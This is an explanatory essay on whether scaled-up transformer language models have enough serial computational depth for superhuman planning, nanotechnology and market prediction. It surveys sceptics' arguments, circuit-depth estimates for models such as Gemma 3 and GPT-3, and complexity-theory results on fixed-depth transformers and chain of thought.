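# Whether scaled-up transformer language models can do the computation that superhuman planning, nanotechnology and market prediction require

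## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on billions or trillions of words to predict what comes next, and this ability lets it answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Almost every such model since 2018, including GPT-3 and today's chatbots, uses the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Since then developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more text and more computing power.

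One of the older doubts about how far scaling can take language models concerns the transformer's design. A transformer carries out the same number of steps for every piece of text it produces, however hard the question is. If a task takes more steps than that, a larger model of the same design may not help. The doubt applies most to tasks that seem to need long computations, such as planning better than any human strategist, designing machines molecule by molecule (nanotechnology in the ambitious sense) or forecasting markets and economies. Whether the argument holds depends on what counts as a step and on how a language model can carry out more of them.

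### How a transformer produces text

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each list separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

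A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the one before it has finished. A transformer's layers are serial because each layer needs the output of the previous one, but thousands of multiplications within a layer can run at the same time. The depth of a computation is the number of serial steps on its longest path, and its total work is the number of operations it performs.

Adding users to a batch increases the total work but not the depth of each answer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a rough calculation for a model with about 100 layers and at least two matrix multiplications in series in each. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, one token takes about 20 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 50 tokens a second. The same hardware can serve many other conversations in those 20 milliseconds.

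The number of layers in a transformer limits the length of any chain of hidden computation, however long the text. Intermediate results do carry over from one token to the next, since layer 50 at the current token takes as input what layer 49 computed for all the earlier ones. But results only move upward through the layers. The output of layer 50 at an earlier token is available to layer 51 at later tokens, and never to layer 1. Only a token that the model has written re-enters at the bottom, so with *L* layers and *T* written tokens, the longest possible chain runs through about *L* × *T* layers. This is why so much of the dispute is about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as tokens and reads back before it answers.

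### Three things a task can lack

"This needs more computation" can mean that a task needs more depth, that is, more steps that must be done in order. In a treasure hunt where each clue is at the place named by the previous one, a hundred people finish no sooner than one. It can also mean that a task needs more total work. Counting a million ballots would take one clerk months, but a thousand clerks can do it in a morning because they can all count at the same time. People also sometimes say it when they lack information, such as the sum on a cheque in a sealed envelope, which no amount of thought can reveal.

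In *LLMs and computation complexity* (2023), Jonathan Marcus, who had built AI systems for high-frequency trading, illustrated depth with two blanks for a language model to fill. One was in the sentence "The richest country in North America is the United States of ___", and the other was the result of applying SHA1, a standard scrambling function, 500 times in a row to a short string. The model does practically the same computation for either blank, although the first needs only recall and the second needs 500 rounds of scrambling done in order, because each round starts from the output of the last.

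Recall matters here because much of skill consists of it. A learned shortcut is a rule acquired in training that gives a good answer without the step-by-step computation that would derive it. For example, someone who remembers that seven eights are 56 doesn't have to add them up. Shortcuts can reduce the computation far more in chess. Lunt, in *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, estimates that there are at least 10^120 possible chess games, but closer to 10^40 if players avoid obvious blunders. A trained player can rule out those blunders at a glance, without repeating the work that someone did earlier to identify them.

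A task that would take enormous depth or work to compute from scratch may take little of either for a system that has learned the right shortcuts. Whether good enough shortcuts exist has to be determined separately for each task.

### The four premises

Four premises make up the argument that scaled-up transformer language models cannot do the computation that superhuman planning, nanotechnology and market prediction require. They are a reconstruction, because several writers make parts of the argument but no known text reasons all the way from the forward pass to these three tasks together.

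1. A forward pass contains few serial steps.
2. Scaling adds few more, because developers get larger models mainly by making the layers wider and training them on more text.
3. Prompting cannot supply the rest. Neither a better-worded request nor an instruction to reason aloud makes up for the missing steps.
4. Superhuman planning, nanotechnology and market prediction each need many serial steps.

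The strong conclusion is that a scaled-up transformer language model cannot do the computation these tasks require. The weak conclusion is that it could in principle, but would need more resources than anyone can supply or make too many errors to be useful. The two conclusions need different evidence. The strong one fails if any single premise fails, for example because one of the tasks has a good enough shortcut or because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning without losing coherence. The weak one can survive many theoretical objections, but it depends on resource requirements and error rates that change from year to year, so anyone who holds it has to keep measuring them.

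*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to a scholarly version of the argument. In it, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues list advanced reasoning, physical simulation, planning and scientific discovery as areas with problems that parallel designs such as transformers "cannot efficiently solve". Physical simulation is close to molecular design, but the list leaves out markets. The word "efficiently" makes this a version of the weak conclusion. They ask whether the field should return to more sequential models and invest in processors with less delay per step. On the paper's companion page, they also count chain of thought among the successful ways to increase sequential computation, which amounts to dropping the premise about prompting.

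### Who has argued it

Steven Byrnes, who bases his picture of intelligence on the neocortex, argued early on that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can search. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (Byrnes 2020) describes thinking as a search through generative models, which are internal models that can produce, and so predict, sensory input. For example, someone who stares long enough at a photograph of a well-camouflaged animal suddenly sees it. More searching gives better results, and people can always search a bit longer. If a transformer roughly simulates the brain's first 100 milliseconds, Byrnes wrote, "then that's all you can ever get". He guessed that one trained layer might approximate one step of the search, in which case GPT-3's 96 layers would cover only the beginning of it.

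One of Byrnes's examples, inventing a better microscope, is close to engineering design. A person tries arrangements of lenses, lasers and filters until one meets the requirements. Working out what a given arrangement does is fairly simple, but Byrnes thinks that going straight from the requirements to the arrangement is almost arbitrarily complex and hopeless to learn directly. He also noted that people store the results of past searches so that the next answer comes at once, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does something similar when it trains on the results of its own search. This is the learned shortcut again, and it makes the argument for a ceiling much weaker wherever a system can run many searches beforehand.

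Byrnes's forecast was pessimistic about transformers but not about AI in general, since he thought it quite possible that another kind of information processing would overtake them. He was also less worried about the shortage of layers than about transformers learning too inefficiently to form new concepts. He gave all of this "very low confidence", and in 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume that he still agrees with it.

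Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made the same argument in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called the reasoning of language models very primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". On his account, the total computation available for an answer is the size of the network, with its 36 or 92 layers, multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whereas a person spends longer on a harder question. Fridman asked whether this was a fundamental flaw, and LeCun said yes.

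The architecture fixes the computation per token but not the number of tokens, which is the second factor in LeCun's formula. A model that writes more when a question is harder therefore also uses more computation on it. LeCun established a limit per token. A limit per question also requires the premise about prompting, that the extra tokens add no useful computation, and this premise needs its own support.

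The most common reply to all these writers is that a model can write down its intermediate steps and read them back, as people do on paper, so the limit on a single forward pass does not apply to a whole answer. A commenter under *LLMs and computation complexity* gave the example of asking ChatGPT to outline a plan and then to list the steps within it, which lets a user solve problems that no constant-time process could.

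LeCun himself answers that the method is wasteful. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him calling chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of getting a next-token predictor to approach reasoning. That is the weak conclusion, and his later statements emphasize search more than steps per token. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in the conversation that LeCun and Manyika (2026) published as *Learning Abstractions*. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, but he doesn't count them as pure LLMs. This makes his claim easier to defend but narrower, because it doesn't cover language models with an added search procedure. In a May 2025 interview that *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he likewise limited his forecast to language models alone, saying that scaling them up is "just not going to happen" as a route to human-level AI.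 He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain.

The programmer Taylor Lunt makes the most explicit argument from the shape of the network in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives around that year. Lunt describes GPT-3 as "an insanely wide, very shallow network", with 96 layers and 49,152 units across at its widest. The width suits graphics processors, and deeper networks are apparently hard to train. He concludes that such a model can't solve problems needing more than 96 steps per token, although the exact figure is too low because each layer contains several serial operations. His example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 rounds to reach 1, and a model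 that hasn't memorised the count would have to produce it in a single pass.

The Collatz count is a good example of a depth limit, but it fits poorly with the rest of Lunt's case. He divides thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step processing, including all arithmetic, "however complex". Deep thinking is the unconscious discovery of new connections, which he supposes the mind carries out in parallel. This division makes the Collatz count shallow thinking, and a model can complete it by writing out the 111 rounds. If language models lack deep thinking, as he says, the reason would be something other than too few serial steps.

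Lunt more or less says so in his follow-up essay. He describes the obstacle there as search through exponentially large spaces, and observes that humanity has long divided this labour among many minds. Since people can divide it, the obstacle is the total work required. He accepts that a model with a scratchpad could in theory teach itself chess from nothing by writing out game after game and noting the lessons, though this would take "an absurd amount of time and money". He also points out that a program can play millions of games of Go against itself in a few days, but nobody can simulate a human body or an economy that way, because the rules are only partly known and the feedback is slow. This shortage of information directly affects market prediction, and a deeper network would be limited by it just as much.

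By the end, Lunt holds only the weak conclusion. In the exchange of comments headed *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, he grants that basically any architecture is technically sufficient at a large enough scale, but estimates that the present one would need too large a scale. His very rough guess is that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, fell short by a factor of at least a million. Closing a millionfold gap would take about 17 years at growth of 2.25 times a year. The guess relies on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, which by his figures needed 10 to 100 billion times more computation to train than to play a game. But that ratio compares learning Go from scratch with playing one game of it. A language model can start from everything people have written about a subject, and how much this reduces the factor is unknown. Lunt still forecasts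 that by the end of 2027 people will broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau, though he says his predictions rest on intuition.

Marcus lowered his estimate of the likelihood of a near-term catastrophe because of his scrambling example. He wrote that "an LLM cannot solve computationally hard problems," but called the whole argument speculative.

The pseudonymous writer delton137 is often grouped with these sceptics, but his reasons differ. In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* he argues that transformers mostly interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and so have trouble finding rules that hold outside that range. A commenter objected that interpolation may not be much of a restriction when the network has learned the space it interpolates in. The post comes closest to the serial argument where it says that a network learns an exact rule only if the algorithm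 is "easily decomposable into a series of matrix multiplies" and training finds it.

He cites a discouraging case of the second condition, a small image-processing network (not a transformer) built by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon. Its layers could in principle compute Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. After more than a million training examples, the minimal version still could not predict two steps ahead, and the extra size a network needed to learn the task rose very quickly with the number of steps. So a network may have enough depth for a computation and still never learn to use it. The four premises leave out this difficulty, though it supports the weak conclusion more than any of Lunt's numbers do. In a mild forecast, delton137 said he was less worried than others about a scaled-up GPT and suspected that a different architecture would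 soon take over.

Another pseudonymous forecaster, writing in 2022, fully accepted the limit on a forward pass but still expected general AI soon, with a median date of about 2030. On this account, a single run of GPT-3 takes constant time, so there will always be a division problem with numbers too large for it to do in one go. Yet the same model wrote working code and kept its stories consistent. The forecaster took this as a sign that much of what people call intelligence fits into a constant number of steps, and added that nothing prevents developers from letting models run for longer. The shallowness that reassured Marcus alarmed this forecaster, because shallow models could already do so much. GPT-3's successes may be weaker evidence for that reading if some of them came from recalling stored answers, which takes very little depth. delton137 pointed out that Codex, the coding model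 that OpenAI derived from GPT-3, often returned small samples of its training code word for word.

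## How many serial steps one forward pass contains

"Layer" is an informal unit, although sceptics such as Lunt and LeCun count layers. One layer contains attention, a feed-forward network and usually some normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. Each takes several operations in sequence, and there is no agreed rule on whether normalisation counts as a separate layer. Calling each half of a layer a layer would double the count without changing the computation.

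### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a stricter measure from complexity theory, circuit depth. A circuit represents a computation as gates joined by wires. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a fixed function to one number, and it can start only when all its inputs have arrived. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor for every gate, the computation takes about that many steps, and adding more processors doesn't make it faster.

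A gate takes at most two numbers, so a long sum needs several steps. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps. If enough gates work in parallel, the first step turns eight numbers into four, the second turns four into two, and the third gives the total. Each step halves what is left, so a sum of *n* numbers takes log2 *n* steps, rounded up. A thousand numbers take 10 steps and a million take 20.

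Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

- In the first hidden layer each unit has a single product to compute and nothing to add. With the zeroing step, that makes 2.
- In the second, each unit computes four products at once (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies the zeroing step (1), which makes 4.
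- The output takes 1 step for its products and 2 for their sum, which makes 3.

The total is 9 serial steps. Widening the layers adds relatively few more. If both hidden layers had 4,000 units instead of four, the total would be only 29, although the number of weights between them would rise from 16 to 16 million.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Circuit size has to be limited, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Finding the shallowest of these is usually infeasible, but any of them that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth. Published depths are upper bounds of this kind, so the true depths may be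 lower.

### From Gemma 3 to GPT-3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such ceilings by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose design Google has published. The figures are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 48 | 8,754 |
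| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each. Another 48 steps convert the token into numbers at the start and produce the prediction at the end, which brings the total to 4,490. Going by the depths given for each component, normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 steps, although it only rescales numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also built an automatic calculator, which gives a higher total of 5,728 because it misses simplifications that a person would spot.

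A different choice of gates changes the count much more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lets a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, in a circuit of at most 10^26 gates. Several simple operations then merge into one gate, and most of the normalisation can run in parallel with other work. The resulting ceiling for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 found with the other choice of gates, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

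For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log2 *d* + log2 *S* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers the model holds for each token) and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from the long sums inside a layer. Three of these run over *d* numbers and a fourth, in the feed-forward network, over 4*d*. One more runs over the *S* tokens that attention reads. The 17 covers the shorter sums and the single operations.

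GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of 12,288 is about 13.6, which rounds up to 14, and the logarithm of 2,048 is 11. Each layer therefore takes 56 + 11 + 17 = 84 steps, and the 96 layers take 8,064. The same formula gives roughly 5,300 steps for Gemma 3 27B, so GPT-3 is the deeper of the two, even though 8,064 is smaller than the 11,662 in the table.

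8,064 steps is 84 times the 96 that Lunt allowed, but most of them are additions within a long sum, which the model can't use until it is complete. The number of useful intermediate results computed in sequence is therefore much closer to the number of layers than to 8,064.

We can compare two of the sceptics' examples with GPT-3's ceiling of 8,064 serial steps. SHA1 scrambles a short string in 80 rounds, so Marcus's 500 applications take 40,000 rounds one after another, far more than the ceiling allows unless cryptographers have missed a shortcut. Lunt's Collatz count from 27 takes 111 rounds. Each round is a simple function of one number and would fit in a single gate as Sheffield and colleagues define it, so the ceiling doesn't rule this task out. GPT-3 might still fail at it, because training may never find weights that carry out the rounds, as happened with the small networks that failed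 to learn the Game of Life.

### Whether reading earlier tokens adds depth

Text length adds very little to the number of serial steps in the formula, although a model can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens. *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) argued that language models can hardly deliberate across tokens, partly because they use a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. In the comments, hmys objected that attention passes internal results forward, so training rewards a model for computing things at one token that help it many tokens later. The objection included a diagram with a column for each token, a row for each layer, and arrows running sideways along the rows. Wyeth conceded the point and wrongly concluded that models can consider a text in greater depth as it gets longer.

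A second commenter, williawa, replied that this went too far. Every move to a later token is also a move up one layer, so the longest path through the diagram has as many steps as there are layers, however many tokens there are. Wyeth pointed to published pseudocode in which attention takes in the entire row to the left. williawa then wrote out the loop for a two-layer model, where each new row depends only on the finished row below it. Wyeth agreed and revised his view to say that models can remember most of their earlier thinking, but the number of layers still limits how many serial steps they have to build on it.

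williawa's account matches how transformers work. A longer text gives the model more total work, because it can compute different things at different tokens side by side. It might, for example, work out 84 × 53 while it is still predicting the filler words before the answer. The only depth that a longer text adds comes from attention summing over more tokens. If GPT-3 could read a million tokens instead of 2,048, the formula would give 93 steps per layer instead of 84, an increase of 11%.

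Unlike transformers, recurrent networks, an older design, pass a result from one token to the next within the same layer, so moving between tokens adds serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the longest path in such a network grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens.

### How depth grows with scale

By this formula, the premise that scaling adds few serial steps depends on whether developers widen the model or add layers. Doubling GPT-3's width would roughly quadruple its parameters but add only 4 steps to each layer's 84, or about 5%. Doubling the number of layers would double both the parameters and the depth.

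Developers have so far deepened their models slowly. Sheffield and colleagues calculated the depth of many openly released models and found that it rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, those a model uses for any one token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore about twice as deep. The Gemma 3 family fits this fairly well, with 27 times as many parameters and 2.6 times the depth in its largest model as in its smallest. Many recent models grow by adding feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Because the experts sit side by side in each layer, extra ones add parameters but almost no depth.

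In an appendix, Sheffield and colleagues extend the trend into the future. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, and depth would then grow with the eighth root. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. The researchers add that somewhat faster growth in depth may turn out to be best. At the eighth-root rate, the millionfold increase in scale that Lunt guessed was necessary would make a model less than six times as deep.

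Sheffield and colleagues count no more than 17,000 serial steps in any open model that reasons in writing. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, but this is a guess, since companies keep those designs secret. A high count can also be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, 12,200 steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rebalances a set of 16 numbers, twice in each of the model's 61 layers. The procedure has no learned parameters and can do almost no reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting figure a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3, another outlier, gets its extra depth from a variant of attention that carries a running state from token to token, and that depth may be more useful.

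For closed models, the best evidence is a statement from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In early September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that Pachocki had responded on X to a press report that Astra runs some of its layers more than once. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

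The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that if a four-layer model runs its second and third layers three times, the data pass through eight layers, so it is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer model. Repeated layers therefore count in Pachocki's comparison. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, but OpenAI has never disclosed the number for GPT-4. Pachocki gave only a ratio, which outsiders can't check.

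Taken at face value, it supports the premise. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and growth of 22% a year from then until September 2026 would be almost exactly a doubling. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. That would be a large jump for a single generation, but Astra's depth would still be in the thousands or low tens of thousands, unless GPT-4 was much deeper than anyone thinks.

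### Why developers prefer width

Developers choose to increase depth slowly, partly for speed. Layers run in order, so each extra one delays every token. Chips also handle wide layers better. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100, a widely used AI chip, needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to run near the chip's full speed. Splitting the same arithmetic into many narrow layers would leave much of the chip idle. Developers can also trade depth for speed by computing attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, which roughly halves the number of operations in series.

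Another reason is that very deep networks are harder to train. Training corrects each layer with a signal that travels backwards from the output through all the layers above, and over many layers this signal can shrink to almost nothing or grow far too large. Modern designs reduce the problem with connections that skip past layers, but some of the difficulty remains.

The benefits of adding layers also shrink quickly, at least for predicting text. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of depth from that of size. They built models with 41, 134 or 374 million parameters and, within each group, narrowed the feed-forward networks as they added layers to keep the total constant. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text.

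Deeper models predicted text better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers. In the largest group, a single-layer model had about twice the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) of the best model. Going from one layer to two helped much more than going from two to four. Past a certain point, extra layers made predictions worse because the feed-forward networks had become too narrow.

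Petty and colleagues also trained the models further on tasks that combine familiar words and structures in new ways, such as turning a sentence into a formal description of its meaning. On three of the four tasks, accuracy levelled off after between two and six layers. Even the deepest models systematically failed when a sentence had a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Because the time per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of layers, Petty and colleagues recommend making transformers shallower than usual.

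This explains why developers put their parameters into width, but it is weak evidence about planning or design. The models were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks involved single sentences, which don't need long chains of computation. The best number of layers also rose from 5 in the smallest group to 24 in the largest. That is almost a fivefold increase for nine times the parameters, much faster than the fourth-root growth in open models. But performance changes so little near the best number of layers that a developer can use fewer and gain speed with little loss.

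### The hundred-step rule

The brain also does a lot in few sequential steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while a person can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do this in about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. This became known as the hundred-step rule.

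A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* made a similar estimate for a reaction that takes 300 milliseconds. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to a limb, which leaves somewhat under 200 milliseconds for thought. At the commenter's rate of one step per millisecond, that allows fewer than 200 steps. The post itself says neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, and even at 100 there would be time for fewer than 20 steps.

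A step by one neuron is more like a layer than a gate, because a neuron combines signals from about a thousand others. If a neuron only computed a weighted sum, each neural step would count as about 12 serial steps by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, and a hundred would count as about 1,200. Their upper bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is almost four times that. The comparison is rough because real neurons do more than a weighted sum, but it gives no reason to think that a forward pass has fewer serial steps than a human glance.

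This weakens any argument that infers a lack of intelligence directly from a small number of steps. People can recognise faces, understand speech and spot a good chess move within the hundred-step limit because they have spent years learning to do so. But planning a military campaign or designing a microscope takes much longer than 300 milliseconds. At a few milliseconds per step, an hour of thought allows several hundred thousand sequential steps, and the brain can continue from its own internal state throughout, whereas an ordinary transformer must write a token after each pass.

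## What complexity theory proves about a fixed number of layers

Which problems are out of reach depends on what they require as well as on the ceiling of a few thousand serial steps. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the size of the input, *n*. It ignores constant factors, so ten layers and ten thousand layers both count as constant depth, as long as the number stays the same while *n* grows.

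### From TC0 to P

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map are both in P.

TC0 and NC1 are two smaller classes inside P that describe what circuits can do in parallel with a number of gates polynomial in *n*. TC0 covers circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays constant as *n* grows. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if at least a set number of them are yes, so it can decide a vote among a thousand people in one step. Two-input gates would need ten steps just to take in all the votes. NC1 covers circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log *n*. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems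 outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

The P-complete problems are the ones in P that look hardest to parallelise. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given a description of the circuit and its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates one at a time, each after the gates that feed it. This takes about *n* easy steps, and nobody knows a general method that needs far fewer steps in sequence. Any polynomial-time computation translates easily into such a circuit, so a fast parallel method for this problem would give one for every problem in P. Most researchers take that as a good reason to think that no such method exists.

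### The bound on a single forward pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits, whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed as the text grows, that every number inside the model has at most about log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens, and that the feed-forward networks need little working memory.

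The limit on bits makes the result realistic. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything relied on infinitely precise numbers, and a single such number can store a text of any length. A number with log *n* bits can point to any token in the text but can't store the whole text. Real models use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, which is a stricter limit once *n* is large enough.

This theorem is unconditional, but most of its consequences depend on unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that a forward pass can't solve perfectly on long inputs, such as deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent or whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. Both problems are P-complete, so they lie outside TC0 only if TC0 is smaller than P, which has not been proved.

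The list also includes AI planning, in the general form of deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to a goal. This result doesn't depend on a conjecture. The problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and a classical theorem shows that TC0 can't contain every problem solvable with that much memory. But the shortest plan can be exponentially long, which makes general planning intractable for practically any computer. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence of a limit specific to a fixed number of layers.

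Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from parallelism itself. If so, any design that is as easy to parallelise as the transformer, and so as cheap to train at a massive scale, will share it. They also construct a transformer that carries out any TC0 circuit written into its prompt. In principle, then, a better-worded request can make a model perform a different shallow computation, but it can't make the forward pass deeper. This supports one half of the premise about prompting. The other half concerns reasoning aloud, and the theorem doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output. (Later theorems show that a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P.)

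### Five cups

Suppose five identical cups stand in a row and someone swaps two at a time, *n* times. Where does each cup end up?

Following the swaps in order takes *n* steps. A faster method represents each swap as a list that gives the new position of the cup in each place, then merges neighbouring lists in pairs until one is left. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the first cup to place 3, the second to place 1 and the third to place 2, so the two lists merge into 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. A helper can merge a pair without knowing the earlier swaps, so all the pairs in a level can merge at the same time. As with the long sums inside a layer, each level halves the number of lists, so a thousand swaps take 10 levels and a million take 20. The total work hardly changes, since a thousand lists need 999 merges, but the depth falls from *n* to log2 *n*.

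The number of levels can stay constant as the number of swaps grows only if each level merges more lists at once. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a helper who merges two lists can look up the result in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Getting through a thousand swaps in three levels means merging ten lists at a time, which requires a table of 120^10, or about 6 × 10^20, entries. With a single level, the table needs an entry for each of the 10^1000 possible sequences of swaps. Width can always replace depth in this way, but in general the width needed grows exponentially.

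Some shuffles allow a better method than a table. With two cups, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and threshold gates can count swaps in a constant number of steps. More elaborate counting works for three and four cups. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that constant depth is enough whenever the arrangements form what algebraists call a solvable group, and that for five cups they don't. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete, which means that any NC1 problem can be rewritten as a five-cup shuffle. A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore make TC0 equal to NC1, which nobody has ruled out but hardly anyone expects.

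Some problems in language resemble the shuffle. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares it to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each noun maps one set of people onto another. Tracking the pieces through a chess game is a problem of the same class.

### How far logarithmic depth goes

The tree method needs so few levels that a real model might have enough layers for it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) showed that transformer layers correspond closely to rounds of messages in a network of computers, each too small to hold the whole input. A transformer can do any task in *R* + 1 layers that such a network can finish in *R* rounds, and the network can simulate a transformer with *L* layers in a number of rounds proportional to *L*.

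A hundred people who set out together on the treasure hunt finish no sooner than one, but they can finish sooner if one person waits at each place. Each person reads the local clue and asks the person at the next place where the clue there leads, so everyone then knows the place two clues ahead. Each further round of questions doubles that distance, and after seven rounds everyone knows the place more than a hundred clues ahead. Sanford and colleagues studied a text version of this task, with *k* jumps from one place in the text to another, and showed that a depth of about log *k* is enough. Transformers they trained on the task followed the same pattern.

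They also showed that logarithmic depth is enough to find which points in a graph are connected. Their proof that fewer layers won't do relies on the unproven assumption that a network of small computers needs at least about log *n* rounds of communication to distinguish one ring of *n* points from two rings of *n*/2 points.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a transformer that can handle any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory when the input is read from left to right. For an input of *n* tokens, it has 4 × log2 *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. Tracking five cups is such a task because there are only 120 possible arrangements to remember. GPT-3 accepts 2,048 tokens, for which the construction uses 49 layers. GPT-3 has 96, so at one token per swap it is in theory deep enough for every five-cup shuffle it can read, although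 no fixed number of layers is enough for shuffles of every length.

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 260,000. The higher figures in the paper's introduction, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding. According to the introduction, 32 layers can also determine whether two points in a network of 128 are connected, but that construction adds *n*³ blank tokens to the prompt as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

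The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) makes this point and describes a less efficient use of layers. When a model updates its representation of a situation with each new token, each update sits in a higher layer than the one before, until no layers are left. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers that handled one swap per layer would run out after 96 swaps.

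Merrill and Sabharwal tested what training does find. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects, up to 1,024 shuffles long, and recorded how far each model got before its accuracy fell below 95%. (They used the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps, which are just as hard.) With a fixed width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fitted the line

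layers = 4.8 × log2 *n* − 15.8.

Doubling the sequence length therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. The fit uses the best of several training runs at each depth, so a typical run does worse.

| Shuffles in sequence | Levels in the tree | Layers in the construction | Layers when trained (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 32 |
| 2,048 | 11 | 49 | 37 |
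| 1,000,000 | 20 | 85 | 80 |

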